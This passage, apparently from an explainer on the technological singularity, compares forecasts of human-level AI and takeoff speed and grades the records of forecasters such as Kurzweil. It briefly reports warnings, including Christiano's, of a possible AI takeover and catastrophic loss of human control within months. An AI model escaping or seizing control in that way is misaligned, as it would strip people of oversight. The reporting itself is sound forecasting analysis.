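More chips would relax that limit, so it doesn't rule out a slower explosion that includes hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent, against 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements, but their order is plausible because the production loop can add the computers that the software loop lacks. Chip production is also the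 slowest loop, so a takeoff that depended on it would probably last years instead of months.

Tasks that only people can do would prevent an explosion, but only while they remained an important part of research. Experiments that must run one after another would usually just delay an explosion, although in Trammell's worst case they would also prevent lasting acceleration. Shortages of power and capital are more likely to cut an explosion short than to stop it from starting, because a software loop could begin on computers that companies already own.

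## How far apart are the forecasts?

When forecasters seem to disagree about the future of AI, it is often because some are estimating when AI will reach human level and others are estimating how long superintelligence will take after that. A single date for "the singularity" doesn't show which of the two estimates it is based on.

### The date of human-level AI

The early forecasters relied mainly on hardware trends. In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Moravec, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), expected cheap machines to have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. Kurzweil based his 2029 date on a similar comparison between computers and the brain, along with a forecast about software.

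The most aggressive current forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives forecasts for two milestones. The first is a *superhuman AI researcher*, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text of *AI 2027*, is more cautious than his former team. His *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives an even chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034.

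Others collect the opinions of many people. On the forecasting website Metaculus, about 1,800 people have forecast the date of a "weakly general" AI and about 1,900 the date of a general one, which must also pass a robotics test. The Forecasting Research Institute reports an expert panel's views in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey, published in 2025, is the latest large one, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

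| Forecaster | Date of statement | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vinge** | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030; no probability |
| **Moravec** | 1998 | Cheap hardware that matches the brain | 2020s; no probability |
| **Kurzweil** | 1999, repeated in 2024 | AI that matches human intelligence | 2029; no probability |
| **AI Impacts survey** | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
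| **Alexander** | 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| **Forecasting Research Institute's experts** | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| **Metaculus** | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 |
| **Metaculus** | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
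| **AI Futures Project** | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| **AI Futures Project** | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

### What moved the newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts repeatedly within a year. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the team expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August he gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three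 months later, everyone on the team thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

The biggest reason for the last change was a METR investigation published on 5 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate is based on the models' benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

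METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

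This is stronger evidence of acceleration than anything available in September, when Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling, but it comes from one company. Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's researchers disagreed with each other. A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Employees using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but overall progress had only doubled.

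Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending the new figures:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| **Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026** | February 2027 |
| **A straight-line projection of research judgement** | July or September 2027 |
| **The rising productivity gain from each point of capability** | July or December 2027 |
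| **Anthropic's index of how much research AI leads** | Late 2027 |
| **Staff reports of their own productivity** | Mid-2028 |

These methods depend heavily on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A few months of unusual progress at Anthropic, or an unrepresentative set of benchmarks, would make several of the dates earlier at once. The team published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought them unlikely to change the main conclusion. Mowshowitz, who had already expected rapid progress, thinks the group's dates are somewhat too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, although he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows the work down.

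### The time from human level to superintelligence

Takeoff forecasts use different starting points and endpoints. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed several groups of AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to suppose that AI could already carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how soon it would then greatly surpass every person in most professions. AI Impacts later asked how soon AI would become "vastly better than humans at all professions" once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

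AI Impacts also asked researchers about an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does most research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that 53 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave this at least an even chance. The question concerns technology in general, so someone who expected AI software to improve explosively while factories and medicine lagged behind could reasonably answer no.

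Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff by its effect on the economy. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow 19 per cent a year. If output doubled between the start of 2028 and the end of 2031, then doubled again in 2032, Christiano would count the takeoff as slow, even though the economy had quadrupled in five years.

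| Forecaster | Date of statement | Interval or event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Müller and Bostrom's survey** | 2012–13 | From AI that can do most professions to AI that greatly surpasses every person in most professions | Medians: 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| **Christiano** | 2018 | World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Expected; no probability given here |
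| **AI Impacts survey** | 2022 | From machines better at every task to machines vastly better at all professions | Median: 60% within 30 years |
| **AI Impacts survey** | 2023 | A feedback loop makes technological progress over ten times as fast in under five years | 53% of respondents gave at least an even chance |
| ***AI 2027*** | April 2025 | From full automation of coding to superintelligence | During 2027; no probability |
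| **AI Futures Project** | February 2026 | The same interval, at 65% of the scenario's pace | Late 2027 to mid-2029; no probability |

The February figures come from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). At the time, they also expected growth in training compute and human research staff to slow, which would have lengthened the takeoff before counting any help from automation. They measure from the automation of coding, while Müller and Bostrom's survey measures from a later point, when AI can already do most professions, which should make the survey's interval shorter. Yet its typical respondent gave only a one in ten chance that the remaining progress would take two years or less, so the different starting points can't explain the disagreement.

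Survey medians can also make a fast takeoff look less likely than forecasters think it is. Suppose a forecaster is certain that human-level AI will arrive in 2030, and sees a 45 per cent chance of superintelligence arriving in 2031 and a 55 per cent chance of it arriving in 2060. Her median interval is thirty years, even though she thinks a one-year takeoff is almost as likely. Subtracting one median date from another can mislead in the same way.

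Christiano was long a leading advocate of the view that AI takeoff would be relatively gradual. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. Mowshowitz reports that by November, Christiano had predicted on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that progress would be very rapid very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and had called for a pause.

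His September warning was about the loss of human control, which is separate from his economic definition. But a takeover by late 2027 would leave no time for a four-year doubling of output unless the doubling had already begun. People would then get little of the advance notice from economic growth that his earlier picture implied.

### Why the dates differ

Much of the spread in the first table arises because the forecasts are for different events. The AI Futures Project's median of 2027 and the expert panel's median of 2050 could both be reported as dates for AGI, but they refer to different events and could both be right. An AI company might prefer automated researchers to human ones in 2027, because software research offers quick experiments and plenty of training data. AI might not outperform 90 per cent of judges, diplomats and head teachers until 2050.

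Definitions don't explain the whole gap. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as demanding a standard as the panel's, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's typical expert evidently gives it far less. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

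Companies' own forecasts can be especially hard to interpret. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the safety group Redwood Research, had to make that prediction precise enough to test before arguing that it was unlikely to come true.

The wording of a question can change the forecast even when the event hardly changes. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. In a review drafted mostly by language models under human direction and checking, Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to the time that economic deployment takes. That explanation doesn't fit the survey well, because both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Occupations consist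 of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The respondents apparently imagined something more difficult when they read about whole occupations. Asking about the same event in different ways also shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years.

Some forecasts depend on a condition that headlines leave out. The expert panel's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. Someone who holds both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows development substantially. If a forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that assumption, and a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, her overall figure would be 45 per cent.

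Forecasters also disagree about how much to rely on benchmark trends. If AI can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, and that length doubles every four months, it will reach tasks of one working month in a little over a year and tasks of one working year in a little over two. Requiring year-long tasks instead of month-long ones therefore delays the date by only about fourteen months. The date depends much more on whether the trend continues and whether tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers represent real work.

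This difficulty led the AI Futures Project to supplement METR's time horizons with forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. Alexander relies on time horizons but lists several ways the trend could mislead him. Performance near the top of the human range may be harder to reach because there is less training data for it, and a shortage of computing power around 2028 may slow progress more than he expects. He also calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, because nobody has observed research with far more AI talent than computing power to support it.

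The last difference is how long an ability demonstrated in a laboratory takes to change the economy. Alexander uses *diffusion gap* for the period between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this will take less than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will take less than ten. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. Adding his ten-year median to his 2034 median for the first milestone gives roughly 2044 for the second. The two dates could be mistaken for a change of mind, but they refer to different milestones.

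A takeoff can be fast by Christiano's definition even if companies adopt AI slowly. If AI improves enormously before most companies use it, output might grow at its ordinary rate until shortly before it doubles within a year. There would then be no four-year doubling before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected several claims that the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been saying the same since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential".

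Whether Altman and Musk are right depends on the meaning of "singularity". Axios defines it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. METR's results suggest that something like this is happening at Anthropic, though Axios pointed out that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers. Kurzweil's singularity, a billionfold expansion of intelligence, hasn't happened. Altman and Musk also lead companies that benefit when investors believe them.

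In September 2026, more than 20 researchers made a more careful claim in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026). They say that automated research could cause an intelligence explosion, which they define as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less, but they don't say that one has begun. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

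They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of people to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced models. As Dong Jing describes the calculation in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of the return to research between about 1.2 and 1.9, from three areas of AI. If AI took over all the research and similar returns persisted, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

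The amount that software must improve to speed up progress depends heavily on where the return falls between 1.2 and 1.9. In the simple growth model, at a return of 1.9, progress becomes ten times as fast after seven doublings of software efficiency, about a 130-fold gain. At 1.2 it takes twenty doublings, about a millionfold gain. *AI 2027* guessed that the cost of training a given model could fall at most about a thousandfold, so at the lower return the improvements might run out before progress becomes ten times as fast.

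The authors acknowledge that limited hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. They still want governments to prepare before they know whether one will happen, because there may be little time to act once an explosion starts. Their proposals include auditors inside the leading companies and the means to limit the speed of progress. Someone can support that advice without expecting superhuman AI soon. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Hinton as expecting AI to close the gap with Albert Einstein within about 20 years, but "maybe not in the next few years".

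Yann LeCun, who is often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, did not take part in the paper. He maintains that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, because a system that learns mainly from text understands the physical world too poorly to predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction. He has long argued that neural networks become unreliable when a problem differs too much from their training examples. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, told reporters in January that people were beginning to recognise the "enormous inertia" of the real world, which would delay a complete transformation of society.

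These objections apply to different parts of the forecast. Murray's objection is about the diffusion gap and would still apply if superintelligence appeared in a laboratory next year. LeCun and Marcus doubt that current methods will reach human level at all. That is a reason to expect a later date, but it is little evidence of how long a takeoff would last once another method succeeded. LeCun's argument is also weaker against a superhuman AI researcher, which would work mostly in code, than against human-level AI in general.

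## How accurate have singularity forecasts been?

In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. They didn't, so his is one of the few forecasts of superintelligence already known to be wrong. Most of the other forecast dates are still in the future, so critics have judged the forecasters on predictions with earlier dates, about pocket computers, benchmark scores and world population.

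### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He claims a score of 86 per cent, which counts the first two groups as correct. An earlier self-assessment, covering 108 predictions, was even more favourable. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he called 89 of them entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a total of 94 per cent.

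For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers through Reddit and the online forum Less Wrong to rate them. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group from the volunteering site Youtopia gave harsher ratings. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Kurzweil did much worse this time, according to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on his record.

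| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kurzweil himself** | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partly correct |
| **Armstrong's volunteers** | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| **Youtopia volunteers** | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| **Armstrong's volunteers** | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Much of the gap between 86 and 42 per cent comes from how the graders interpreted the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he marked this correct because he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he called this essentially correct, partly because he counted each of the several processors in a modern chip as a computer. His evidence that computers were commonly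 part of clothing included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Armstrong's instructions, which he reprints in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, ruled out such generous readings. They told volunteers to give no credit for ambiguity and to ask whether someone in 1999 could have made a profit by believing the prediction.

The graders also divided the text differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about conventional roads true, which gives a score of 50 per cent, but the passage would be a miss if graded as one prediction. Armstrong had told the volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions, so "computers will get faster" would have earned as much as a correct prediction nobody else had made.

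The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, objects to adding up votes. When he averaged the scores for each of the 105 statements about 2019, only three came out as "true", while 32 were close to a unanimous "false". Luu also marked a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7 per cent of them accurate. He marked strictly, and Wikipedia's editors chose the list, so this figure isn't comparable with the other scores. Under the same marking, though, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10, so Kurzweil's score looks fairly ordinary beside theirs.

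The volunteers' marks for 2009 are probably the fairest of these, although each statement got only about three assessments. Nobody knows whether 42 per cent is good, because no one asked a comparable group in 1999 to predict the same things. Armstrong judged Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", which seems right.

### Late, or still receding?

Kurzweil's main defence is that several of his failed predictions were only a few years early. He predicted that by 2009 a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second (20 petaflops), which a critic called "wildly, laughably wrong". The fastest supercomputer in 2010 was nearly eight times too slow, but IBM was already building Sequoia, which was designed for 20 petaflops and began operating in 2012.

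Both men were describing the same error. An eightfold shortfall is large, but it is only three doublings, or three years for a technology that doubles every year. Armstrong's volunteers had to allow Kurzweil two years of grace, until 2011, so the prediction failed even under their rules, though readers could still have learned something from it about where supercomputers were going.

Kurzweil's forecasts of life expectancy have been much less accurate. In 2001, as Luu recounts, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years. By 2016 he expected this to happen in 2029, and by 2024 he expected it between 2029 and 2035, so it was still five to eleven years away. His estimate of the yearly gain had also fallen from almost six months to about four, when on his theory it should have risen steeply. Luu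 points out that even the earlier figure was generous, since American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years per year.

In the 2020 grading, Armstrong's volunteers marked only the predictions for 2019. *Halfway to the Singularity* wrongly credits that grading with finding that many of the missed predictions for 2009 had since come true. Armstrong only passed on a suggestion that they had. The suggestion may well be correct, and somebody could test it by marking the 2009 list again.

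Kurzweil's accuracy also seems to vary by subject. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that he overestimates how much hardware and biology will change, but that his software forecasts hold up well. Speech recognition, automatic captions and translation apps all arrived roughly when Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book, but carbon nanotubes did not replace silicon. This is one person's impression, though it is consistent with what has happened since 2005. Computing prices have fallen more slowly than Kurzweil expected, and AI has improved anyway.

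### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is 20,000 dollars, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Turing never specified how long his test should last or who should judge it, so the two men had to. Their rules, set out in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are demanding:

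- Three judges each hold text conversations with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
- At least two of the three judges must take the computer for a human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The candidates may invent their life stories. A committee of three chooses the judges and the people who compete with the computer. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, hold two seats and together choose the third member.

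Kurzweil has been careful about early claims that a machine has passed the Turing test. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014 for passing a Turing test, he published a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), an item about the bet, reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

Later experiments are far more serious. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge chat with a person and an AI model at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. If the two were indistinguishable, judges would pick the model half the time. They picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture well, and 36 per cent of the time without that persona.

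Judges took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23 per cent of the time, so some of them can't have asked very searching questions. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes a later round with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per conversation. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 per cent, and ELIZA 17 per cent. LLaMa had also scored 56 per cent in five-minute conversations, so tripling the time made no difference for the one modern model tested in both rounds. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, which suggests the result isn't confined to English, though only 36 people completed that experiment.

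These results do not settle the bet, whose two-hour interviews are eight times as long as the longest of these conversations with GPT-5. The committee includes Kapor or his representative, so it is unlikely to appoint judges who spend the time on small talk, as most of the participants did. A determined judge could teach a candidate an unfamiliar game and check an hour later whether it still remembered the rules. The models' dependence on a persona matters less than it might seem, because the rules do not stop a computer's makers from writing one. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to forecasters on the website Metaculus, and their combined estimate of Kurzweil's chance of winning has stood at 85 per cent.

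If Kurzweil wins the bet, people will still disagree about what the result shows. He and Kapor treat the Turing test as a measure of human-level intelligence, but Benjamin Bergen, one of the experimenters, thinks it increasingly measures something else. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, he explains that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and calls what they displayed "humanlikeness". *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) separates the dispute over whether language models have passed from the one over whether passing requires thought. A win would vindicate Kurzweil's 2005 prediction, which was about conversation, but it wouldn't settle his later, stronger prediction that AI will do everything a human being can.

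A narrow loss for Kurzweil would also be hard to interpret. In a film he made about the singularity, an AI character fails the test in 2029, which wins Kapor the bet, and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil argues that his vision would still have been "essentially correct", since his critics expect the event to take centuries or never to happen. He has a point about the critics, but without a written deadline, a forecaster could decide afterwards how much lateness to allow and would hardly ever be wrong.

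### Friday 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot gave their forecast an exact date, and it has now passed. Their curve of 1960 for the size of the world's population was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. For the year 2000 the denominator is 26.87 raised to the power 0.99, or about 26, so the formula gives 6.9 billion people. The United Nations estimate for that year is about 6.1 billion, so after forty years the forecast was roughly 12 per cent too high, a smaller error than that of many official projections.

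| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| **1960** | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| **1980** | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| **1990** | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| **2000** | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| **2010** | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| **2020** | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

On the day itself there were about 8.3 billion people.

The forecast failed earlier than the totals in the table suggest. Until the mid-1990s the population was larger than the curve required, so the totals alone made the forecast look accurate, or even a little cautious. But the curve also requires growth to keep speeding up, with each doubling taking about half of the time that remains. In 1970, with 57 years left, the next doubling was due before 2000, but it took until about 2014. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and has fallen ever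 since. By 2020 the curve required growth of 14 per cent a year, and the actual rate was about 1 per cent.

Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have fewer than two and a half today. Smaller families broke the feedback loop between population and technology, starting in the richest countries, where technology was most advanced. Forecasters could not have predicted this from two thousand years of data, because no large society in that time had been rich enough for it to happen.

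A singularity date extrapolated from hyperbolic growth therefore depends on every link in the feedback loop holding until that date. If a link breaks, the change will show in the doubling time decades before it shows in the total. For AI, too, if the time needed to double some measure of ability stops shrinking, a forecast based on a finite-time singularity is already failing, even if the latest models are ahead of the predicted curve.

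But the population curve failed because people chose to have fewer children, which doesn't apply to software, so its failure is weak evidence about whether AI will follow such a curve for a while, or how far. It is more useful to compare how much growth happens before the curve breaks. The population grew about sixfold, or fewer than three doublings, from 1700, when the accelerating pattern seems to have begun, until the pattern broke around 1970. An AI feedback loop that broke after three doublings would disappoint people who expect an explosion, but one that broke after fifteen would first multiply AI's abilities more than thirty thousandfold, which would matter far more to the people living through it than the curve's eventual failure.

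### Is AI always twenty years away?

In 1965, the same year as Good's paper, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Predictions like his led to the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Twenty years is convenient for a forecaster because it is soon enough to interest people but far enough off that few will remember to check.

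In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away against 95 dated predictions. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years away, which accounted for more than a third of the predictions. Most fell outside that range, so "always" is an exaggeration. The predicted dates varied widely, and the newer predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed.

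The study also mistakenly concluded that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. In 2016, AI Impacts found that the column used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error doesn't affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years, which didn't depend on that column.

More recent forecasts fit the joke less well. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and the expert panel of 2026 both gave medians 24 years ahead, just inside the range, but Metaculus forecasters give two to six years and the AI Futures Project about one. The predicted date has not always receded over time, either. Sarma and colleagues point out that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median for machines that do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier, and their median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier,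 from 2164 to 2116. Kurzweil never fitted the pattern, because he has kept to the same date, which was thirty years away in 1999 and is three years away now.

The experts' forecast moved by 48 years between two surveys a year apart, which suggests it had little basis. The shift does show that the experts respond to events, unlike people who always answer "twenty years."

Old failures also count against some claims more than others. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predictions of a date from conditional predictions, such as Robin Hanson's 1994 claim that a human-level AI that was easy to copy and cheap to run would put ordinary people out of work. Simon's date was wrong, but nothing since has tested Hanson's claim, because its condition has not yet been met. The intelligence explosion is also a conditional prediction, about what will happen once AI can do AI research, so sixty years of missed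 dates for human-level AI are a good deal of evidence about the people who give dates but very little about takeoff. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applies the same approach to five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 book and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers had hoped for a significant advance in a single summer.

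### Too slow and too fast

The best recent evidence that forecasters have been too cautious comes from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament that included questions on AI progress. It asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, including that one, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of under 10 per cent, and the experts about 25 per cent.

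Four surprises of that size look like more than bad luck, but they are not four separate tests, since all of them depended on how fast language models would improve after 2022. Both groups underestimated that acceleration, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters do well on elections and wars partly because they assume that things will go on much as before, and that assumption made their forecasts worse here.

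*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction, at least at first. It predicted that by the middle of 2025 AI agents would score 85 per cent on a well-known test of repairing software, but the best models that August scored about 75 per cent. Like Kurzweil, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they reported a shortfall. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, so a year of the scenario was taking about eighteen months.

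Nine months later the scenario looked more accurate. Its multipliers for algorithms imply that AI as a whole advances about 1.25 times as fast as normal in early 2026 and twice as fast in January 2027. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was 1.7 times, which is roughly on schedule. That estimate covers only one company and relies on METR's guess about causes, so it is weak evidence. But the forecast had looked about 50 per cent too fast in February, and by the autumn events had nearly caught up with it on its most important measure.

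### From gadgets to an event that happens once

If Kurzweil's predictions tend to come true ten years late, correcting his remaining dates puts human-level AI in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If they tend to take twice as long as he says, the dates become 2059, counting from his 1999 book, and 2085, counting from his 2005 book. The 2085 date agrees surprisingly well with computing prices, which at their recent pace will reach the level he needs for 2045 only in the 2080s. The 2059 date fits the progress of AI badly, since many of the people who build it now consider even his original 2029 date cautious. No single correction suits both dates, because they depend on different things, and his record on wearable computers doesn't show how accurate he is about either.

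Kurzweil's 147 predictions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many depend on the same assumption, that the price of computing will keep falling exponentially. These predictions tend to be right or wrong together, so checking them tests that assumption many times but hardly tests the rest of his theory. His accuracy fell from 42 per cent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 per cent for those twenty years ahead. In 2005 he placed the singularity forty years ahead, and nobody has a track record at that distance.

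Nobody has a track record of forecasting a takeoff, however far ahead. Sarma and colleagues observe that the whole field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its probabilities. If a forecaster gives rain a 10 per cent chance on each of a hundred days, we can check her forecasts by counting the days it rained. But an intelligence explosion would happen only once, so if it followed a 10 per cent forecast, we couldn't tell whether the forecaster had been badly wrong or merely unlucky.

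For now, only the steps that a forecast says must come first can be graded. Luu found that the people with the best records knew their subject in detail and reviewed their own mistakes, which is easier when a theory makes predictions that can be checked early. *AI 2027* gave a speed-up for each stage of its scenario, so readers could tell within a year that progress was behind schedule and later that it was catching up. Kurzweil's price forecasts allow the same kind of check on his 2045 date, and prices have fallen too slowly for most of the time since he published them. His prediction that people will merge with machines offers fewer such checks, but he did expect robots the size of blood cells to be practical by 2030, which can be checked soon.

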